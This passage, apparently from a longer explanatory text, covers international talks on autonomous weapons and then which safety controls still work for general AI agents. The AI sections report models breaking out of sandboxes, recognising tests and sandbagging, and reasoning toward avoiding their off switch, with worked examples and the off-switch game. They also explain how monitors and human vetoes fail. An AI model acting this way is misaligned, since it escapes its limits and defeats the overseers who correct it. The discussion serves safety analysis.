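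Three top officials must normally review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must do so again before the forces field it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that it will stop or ask for more input if it cannot. The 2023 revision also set up a working group to support these reviews, which Scharre (2023) describes as putting the "bureaucratic machinery" in place.

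Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles on operations;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Mines and cyber operations fall outside the directive altogether.

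The ship's gun would therefore be exempt, while the loitering drone would need both reviews. The two philosophers draw much the same division as the directive, but on different grounds. However, the directive is a department's instruction to itself, which the department can waive or rewrite.

A US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. They would be "on the loop", a role the directive already allows for supervised weapons. They would be prone to the same lapses as other people who supervise automated systems.

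### Limits that a designer can build in

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts mines and incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) accepts that wording as an alternative to "meaningful human control", because how a text describes control matters more than which term it uses.

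The draft is more useful than either phrase because it lists measures that engineers and commanders could carry out. Most of these measures limit what a weapon can do after launch.

**Types of target.** The December draft would restrict these weapons to military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asks for a narrower limit, to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its usual route. A drone with a stored image of the bus wouldn't detect the change. A tank is a much safer target because it remains a military object wherever it is, though there may still be civilians around it.

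People can control a weapon by limiting where it searches and for how long. Shortening each side of a loitering drone's square search area from 20 kilometres to 10 cuts the ground that planners must check for hospitals from 400 square kilometres to 100. A shorter flight leaves less time for their findings to go out of date.

One form of human control is a cap on how many times a weapon may attack before a person renews its permission. If one attack in 20 hits the wrong target, a weapon capped at two attacks will make 0.1 mistakes on average and can't make more than two. A weapon capped at 100 attacks will average five. The cap limits the number of mistakes even if nobody knows the error rate.

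**Mission parameters.** Under the December draft, a weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. A drone sent to attack radars would clearly break this rule if it found none and began to target trucks with tall aerials, but not if it flew around a storm. Extending the search by five kilometres is harder to classify. Israel proposed prohibiting only changes that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that a system may lawfully update itself within limits people have already set. But a drone can't check whether a change would violate the law, while an engineer can lock a target list so that the learning software can't alter it.

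**Deactivation.** The draft requires that people be able to switch the weapon off in good time "and/or" that it destroy or disable itself. A commander can use a switch-off command to respond to new information, unless jamming blocks it. A timer works without a communication link. Because the draft says "and/or", a weapon with only a timer could satisfy it, even if the commander learned of a mistake a minute after launch and couldn't stop the weapon.

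The draft gives no numbers for these limits. States can agree on such numbers, as they did in the CCW's rules on mines. Under those rules, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran past midnight. By then the text had lost several parts of the December draft:

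| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human role** | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| **Making and transferring weapons** | States should not make, acquire or transfer weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law | The chair deleted this paragraph on 3 September |
| **Design and development** | The rules apply to design, development and use | No reference to design or development |
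| **Ethics** | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that most states supported. Human Rights Watch also regrets the loss of four requirements that the Red Cross had called essential: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft did not contain them, but the draft the chair circulated in July did.

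Accounts differ on how much the text's legal scope shrank. Human Rights Watch reports that the text keeps only international humanitarian law, the law on how to conduct a war. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the group behind the text, told a later meeting that it refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to a United Nations transcript. Norway holds that such a phrase would also cover human rights law where it applies in war.

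Delegations argued for days about reversing the order of "judgement" and "control." Israel thought the old order could imply that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Pakistan replied that if the text explicitly described only the judgement as human, someone could read "control" as a machine controlling itself.

The definition of an autonomous weapon also changed. The December draft already covered weapons whose targets people describe only in general terms. A later version excludes weapons aimed at a specific target or a "specific group of targets". Just before the adoption, which took place without a vote, in den Bosch said, according to another United Nations transcript, that a specific group includes a particular formation the attackers have identified, but not a class of objects from which the weapon chooses. The drone that hunts for any radar therefore still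 counts as autonomous, and its classification depends on its capability, not the purpose its makers had in mind.

None of this is legally binding yet. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control.

### Is control before launch enough?

The sharpest disagreement in the final week was over a proposal from Ireland. It would have required people both to judge an attack lawful and to remain able to act on that judgement while the weapon operates. Singapore objected that this is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene (United Nations, 2026).

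The Red Cross agrees with part of this. It says the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, and that this doesn't always require direct control of the weapon. For example, a gunner can't recall a shell, but we still consider artillery to be under human control because the gunner knows where the shell will land and roughly what is there.

But a shell lands within a minute or so. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a weapon operates (United Nations, 2026). Suppose each minute brings a 1% chance of a change that would make the attack wrong, such as a school bus stopping beside the target. Over the gun's five seconds, the risk is less than one in 1,000. Over the drone's two hours, it is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Limiting the drone to ten minutes would reduce the risk to just under 10%. The 1% is invented, but with any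 steady rate of change, the risk rises the longer the weapon operates.

Norway therefore accepted that a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always. The laws of war require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Norway read the Irish proposal as requiring only that somebody be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon when the law requires one. This largely answers Singapore, because the law doesn't require anyone to make a fresh judgement during a five-second engagement.

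Pakistan also pointed out that if the rule requires only a careful decision at the start, a diligent commander satisfies it whatever the weapon does afterward. Taking care doesn't guarantee that the commander can affect the outcome.

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) identifies target selection without human intervention as the core feature of an autonomous weapon. When the loitering drone takes off, there may be no particular target to verify. The commander can verify only a category of target and an area, and has to rely on the drone for the rest.

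Control before launch seems to be enough if the weapon acts before the relevant facts are likely to change, or if it operates where few changes would matter, such as a stretch of sea that contains only warships. A weapon that searches a populated area for hours needs further control, which a working link to a person who receives fresh information would provide. If jamming makes that unrealistic, the remaining option is to shorten the mission so that the original judgement still holds when the weapon strikes.

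### A new treaty or existing law?

The Red Cross wants a treaty to go beyond these measures and ban autonomous weapons that target people. Soldiers become protected as soon as they are wounded or surrender, but a sensor that detects a human shape may not detect either change. The Red Cross also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. Campaigners also warn of biased algorithms and object to letting machines decide who dies, even if the machines are accurate. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations jointly warned that armed forces could come to depend on these weapons before any rules exist.

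By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding agreement. Seventy of them belong to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

Russia, the United States and some others think existing law is sufficient, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own methods. Russia and the United States both argue that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) gives examples such as munitions that disarm themselves, more precise targeting, and defences that reduce troops' need to fire immediately in self-defence. A broad ban might prevent some of these improvements.

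The argument is weaker against the particular limits than against a ban on all autonomous weapons, which few of the treaty's supporters now propose. Existing law requires attackers to limit a weapon's effects, but two states could disagree in good faith about whether a two-hour search meets that requirement, and each would judge its own case. A maximum duration would settle that disagreement. The Pentagon's directive already requires designers to keep attacks within a set time and area, so the United States can hardly object that such limits are unworkable.

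Checking compliance would be harder. If the same missile can be autonomous in one mission and semi-autonomous in another, inspectors can't count autonomous missiles as they count nuclear warheads. Investigators would need mission records, which armies rarely share. Limits on use could still influence training and design in countries that take their obligations seriously, but they would be weak protection against countries that don't.

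The CCW's Review Conference considered the group's report from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on rules. Decisions need consensus, so a single objection could block the proposal. Advocacy groups said most of the obstruction came from Russia, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Early on 21 November, the members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Anews reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

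Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and noted that a binding agreement is still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both are fair. The earlier mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the CCW. After CCW members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, a group of states wrote a separate treaty in 1997 that banned them. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and five European members began to withdraw in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could take effect without Russian or American consent, though it would not bind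 either country.

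## Which of these controls still work as AI becomes more general?

Engineers developed most controls for autonomous machines by listing what a machine could do and deciding what to prevent. Nobody can write such a list for a general agent, which can use many tools and write its own programs. Five controls recur in factories, aircraft, taxis and weapons: a bounded domain, testing before release, an independent monitor, a human veto and an off switch. Each depends on assumptions about the machine, only some of which hold for a general agent.

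### A bounded domain

A pipeline crawler stays in its domain because it cannot get through the steel pipe, and a chess program does because it can only output chess moves. In both cases, the designers assumed they had found and closed every way out.

Developers try to do the same for software agents with a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from whatever the agent isn't supposed to reach. But an agent that can read files and write programs may find a way out that the developers missed, such as a password in an old document.

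Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often Anthropic's models did something like this in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so these rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary work. They also don't show how well a properly built sandbox would contain these models.

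The models behave much better, but their behaviour doesn't confine them the way the pipe physically confines the crawler. Mythos 5.2 usually stays in its sandbox, but the exceptions, at 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios, still number about 56.

Limiting which other systems an AI can connect to carries over better to general AI. CLARA 2, the assistant that telephones patients, can't prescribe medicine because it has no link to a prescribing system. But people buy a general agent because it can do many kinds of tasks, and each connection they remove makes it less useful.

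### Testing before release

If an engineer runs 3,000 independent tests on a machine without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and that the machine behaves the same way in both. Testing for NASA's DART spacecraft did not meet the first assumption, because the simulated receiver was more accurate than the real one. The second assumption seems obviously true for a thermostat.

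Volkswagen's diesel cars violated the second assumption. In 2015 the company admitted that their software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately, but a general model can come to distinguish a test from a real job without anyone intending it, because it has learned a lot about what tests look like.

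Some models have already altered their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than Anthropic's other recent models did. A model might also "sandbag", or perform below its ability, which would hide a dangerous skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

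Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the jobs it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and it recognises nine tests in ten. A thousand tests would then turn up about two failures, instead of the 20 they would if it recognised none. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no less wrong. A model that suspects a test may still act as it would in a real job, but test results alone can't show whether it does.

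Test scores can also mislead for more mundane reasons. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that scores can change with the order of the answer options, and that a model may handle a user's first message well but respond badly by the fifth. Tests can also be hazardous, because a model with internet access is not confined the way a car on a test track is. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models this access.

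Testing is still a good way to find faults in a general agent, but it is much weaker evidence that none are left. Developers therefore depend more on watching the agent after release and on releasing it to a few users first, as robotaxi companies do with new software.

### An independent monitor

Run-time monitors need a danger they can measure, a safe state to fall back on, and a controller that can't alter them. The first requirement is hardest to meet for a general agent. A monitor can compute the distance to a wall, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a paragraph is to defamation.

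Many of an agent's actions can be counted or measured, though. A cap on spending, emails or deleted files works on a general agent much as it would have worked on Knight Capital's trading software, as long as ordinary software outside the agent enforces it. The designer has to choose carefully which quantity to cap. If the cap is $1,000 per payment and the agent has to settle a $5,000 invoice, it could easily make five payments of $1,000 without any bad intentions. A cap on the daily total would prevent that.

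When no numerical limit can define which actions are safe, developers can use a second AI model to monitor the first. Engineers can't verify this model as they would a simple monitor, and it may share the first model's faults. If both models learned from similar data, they may misread the same situations, much as Ariane 5's two guidance units failed on the same input.

### A human veto

An engineer who approves the crawler's passage through a valve can look at the valve, but someone supervising a general agent often learns about a proposed action from a summary the agent wrote. A faulty heading display still shows a heading, whereas a summary can omit a detail that would have changed the supervisor's mind. The veto then depends on the agent's honesty, which varies between models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models.

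The number of actions is a separate problem. If an agent takes 400 actions an hour and a person needs a minute to check each one, an hour of the agent's work takes six hours and 40 minutes to review. If only irreversible actions need approval, and these are 1% of the total, the person has four to check each hour and 15 minutes for each. Software can easily flag payments and deletions, but a sentence in an email that commits the company to a delivery date is harder to flag.

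The person may also lack the expertise to judge the work, which is Bainbridge's old objection to having people supervise a computer that outperforms them. In some fields, checking the work is much easier than doing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A simple program can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. A person still has to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly, but the statement is only a few lines long. For most office work, no comparable program exists to check the results.

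### An off switch, and why a planner may avoid it

An off switch seems the control most likely to keep working as AI becomes more general, because the person who presses it doesn't need to understand the machine. But the switch has to reach the whole machine, and stopping has to be safe. A general agent may have started programs on other computers, so its operators need to keep track of them. And if a hospital comes to depend on an agent, turning it off may harm patients.

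Relying on an off switch also assumes that nothing in the machine works against it. This is true of an autopilot, because it computes a rudder angle from the heading error and the turning rate, and the off switch is not part of that calculation.

A planner instead predicts the results of several possible courses of action and takes the one with the best score. Suppose a delivery robot scores 100 points for a completed delivery and can use either of two corridors. In the first, there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off, so the expected score is 95. The second is empty but longer, which takes off one point, so the score is 99. The robot takes the second corridor because being switched off would prevent the delivery. Nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, and it would score nothing for staying on once the parcel had arrived. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same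 point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

Being able to plan doesn't by itself give a system a reason to avoid its off switch. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) separates agents that react by rule, such as thermostats, from goal-based agents, which plan, such as a robot that works out its own path. The pipeline crawler is a goal-based agent, but it has no reason to avoid its off switch because its model of the world contains only the pipe. Similarly, a chess program looks many moves ahead, but it models the board and not its power supply. To avoid a switch, a planner must represent the switch or the people who use it and have some action that affects them, and general agents can meet both conditions.

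This argument shows what a capable planner would have a reason to do, but not that today's agents do it, because a language model isn't built to add up expected scores. It does fit one pattern in Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1, since an agent can overstep a limit simply because the limit blocks its task. Anthropic found problem actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and says they were aimed at completing the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal.

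### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a planner would prefer to leave its switch alone. Their game has a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
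- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Suppose also that the human knows which case it is and decides rationally. The human allows the action in the good case, for +10, and presses the switch in the bad case, for 0. Waiting for the human's decision is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is better than acting at once (−2) or switching off (0).

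The human's decision is valuable to the robot because it carries information. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. In this example, waiting for a coin flip would be worth −1.

The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and also if the human makes mistakes. The last column of the table gives the human error rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile, assuming the human is equally likely to err in good and bad cases.

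| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Gain over the next best option | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Any error at all |

A robot that is 99% confident and expects the human to be wrong more than about one time in 50 does better, by its own estimate, if it bypasses its off switch. Sometimes that would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that is 99% confident and mistaken would reason the same way about a competent adult.

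The incentive also faded under a gentler model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the real evidence, and that adding more uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions available. That is discouraging for controlling general agents, which have more actions available than narrow systems.

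The game has two larger limitations. First, the robot can learn only from the human's decision, whereas a real agent might do better by disabling the switch, gathering more information itself, and deciding later. Second, the game assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the human. A press of the switch gives no useful information to a planner that scores only completed deliveries, and developers have no reliable way to check which kind of goal a trained model has.

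### Making shutdown neutral

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and two colleagues took another approach in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. One of their methods adjusts the agent's scoring so that being shut down earns as many points as carrying on. If someone pressed the delivery robot's switch, the robot would get the same 99 or 100 points it would otherwise have expected.

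The robot's reward for being shut down has to be set exactly. If it is too small, the robot still avoids the switch, and if it is too large, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off. Even the right amount only makes the robot indifferent to shutdown, so it has no reason to give up any reward to repair a broken switch or to make sure that a program it starts can be stopped too. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to do both, but none of the methods they examined achieved everything they wanted.

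### What is keeping the risk low now?

Anthropic currently rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its models as low. In its August 2026 risk report, the company first claims that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", then addresses how it trained them and whether its safeguards would limit any harm. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have underestimated its models' covert capabilities, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as developers scale models up.

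METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as fairly light and based entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The report dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and one other model, so the review doesn't cover the better-behaved Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively accepts the low rating for that model but calls such assessments ultimately "a function of vibes". Airliner designers, by contrast, must meet a stated limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

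People can safely leave a thermostat alone because its wiring sets fixed limits on what it can do. General models lose this safeguard as developers make them more capable with each release. Safety will then have to depend more on the other controls, and people disagree sharply about whether those controls can provide it.

### Ordinary safety engineering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that these controls can still work as AI becomes more general. For safety, they would rely on familiar measures around the model, such as circuit breakers, fail-safes, audits, monitoring, and giving each program only the access it needs, rather than on a model with perfect values. They also expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for people to adapt these measures, and they expect careless companies to lose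 business. The robotaxi industry supports the last point so far, since Cruise closed after its 2023 crash while Waymo expanded.

Engineers have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Boeing redesigned MCAS after 346 people died, and Uber restored its car's emergency brakes after a pedestrian's death. This method depends on early failures being small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. Slow adoption helps keep failures small in hospitals and factories, but a software update can reach every user in a day, as the stalled robotaxis in Wuhan illustrate. Failures may also be hard to notice in a model that behaves better when it detects a likely test. Narayanan and Kapoor's measures are still worth having, since most of them don't require anyone to trust the model, but their optimism about timing is harder to defend.

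### Is full control impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no measures will be enough for AI that is much more intelligent than people. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a driverless car to stop:

- Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
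- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to one.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has calculated that exercise would be good for them.

The car becomes more helpful with each step down the list, but the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy argues that no option on the list gives people both safety and control, and that nobody can fully predict, explain or verify a system more intelligent than themselves.

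That may be true of full control, but engineers have rarely had full control of anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will finish. Programmers still prove that particular programs finish, and a watchdog timer can stop the ones they can't analyse. Similarly, an impossibility result about all superintelligent systems wouldn't show that a particular agent with a spending cap and no internet connection can't be controlled.

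Yampolskiy's argument is stronger if a single failure would be irreversible. A control with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a century. That would be excellent for a lawnmower but unacceptable for a system that could permanently escape human control, and nobody can currently show that the annual risk for such a system is even as low as 1%.

### Tools instead of agents

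Aguirre accepts that people couldn't control superhuman AGI and concludes that they shouldn't build it. The proposed alternative is "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. To enforce this, governments would cap the computation used to train and run a system. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would get some legal protection. Aguirre thinks enforcement is practical because only a few companies make the specialised chips these systems need.

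Adewumi and colleagues ask for less, accepting autonomous AI if people responsibly oversee it and objecting only to systems that set their own objectives without such oversight. This position relies heavily on the human veto.

A short program that runs a chatbot in a loop and lets it use other software is enough to make it an agent. A very capable and general tool could therefore easily be turned into the combination that Aguirre wants to prevent. A cap on computation would limit how capable that tool could be, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they halve the amount needed each year, a system that needs eight times the cap today will fit under it in three years. Governments would have to agree to keep lowering the cap.

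In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that people could get the benefits of general AI from a large collection of separate services. To plan a new railway, one service might propose routes, another estimate costs, and a third check their work for flaws, while people chose between the results. Each service would have a bounded task, a budget and a deadline. None would need long-term goals of its own, so none would have much reason to avoid being switched off.

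Services that are safe separately can still cause trouble together. During the flash crash of 2010, many trading programs did their own narrow jobs while the market collapsed and recovered within minutes. The AI market has also moved toward general models. Training on broad material turned out to improve performance on particular tasks, and Anthropic now sells a single model for coding, finance and the sciences. A company can still use that model to provide separate services by starting each job afresh and giving it only the tools it needs. This keeps part of Drexler's design, but the boundaries come from permissions, and the model behind each service could do far more than its job.

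The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would favor agents over tools. One reason is speed. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the software needs five seconds for each, and a person takes a minute to approve each. The job takes almost 22 minutes with approval and 1 minute 40 seconds without, so a company that skips approval finishes 13 times as fast. The other reason is that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on. A developer who wants the best tool may therefore end up building an agent.

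This has largely proved true since then, as the leading developers all sell agents. But competition doesn't always lead to more autonomy. Regulators don't let airlines fly without pilots, even though it would save the airlines money. Unreliable agents are also expensive, and ExxonMobil's reviewers allowed their data-engineering agent to do less than it was capable of.

AI developers also sometimes limit their models' abilities. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 roughly level with its earlier Opus 5.5 in certain research skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says this did not affect the model's abilities as a coding agent.
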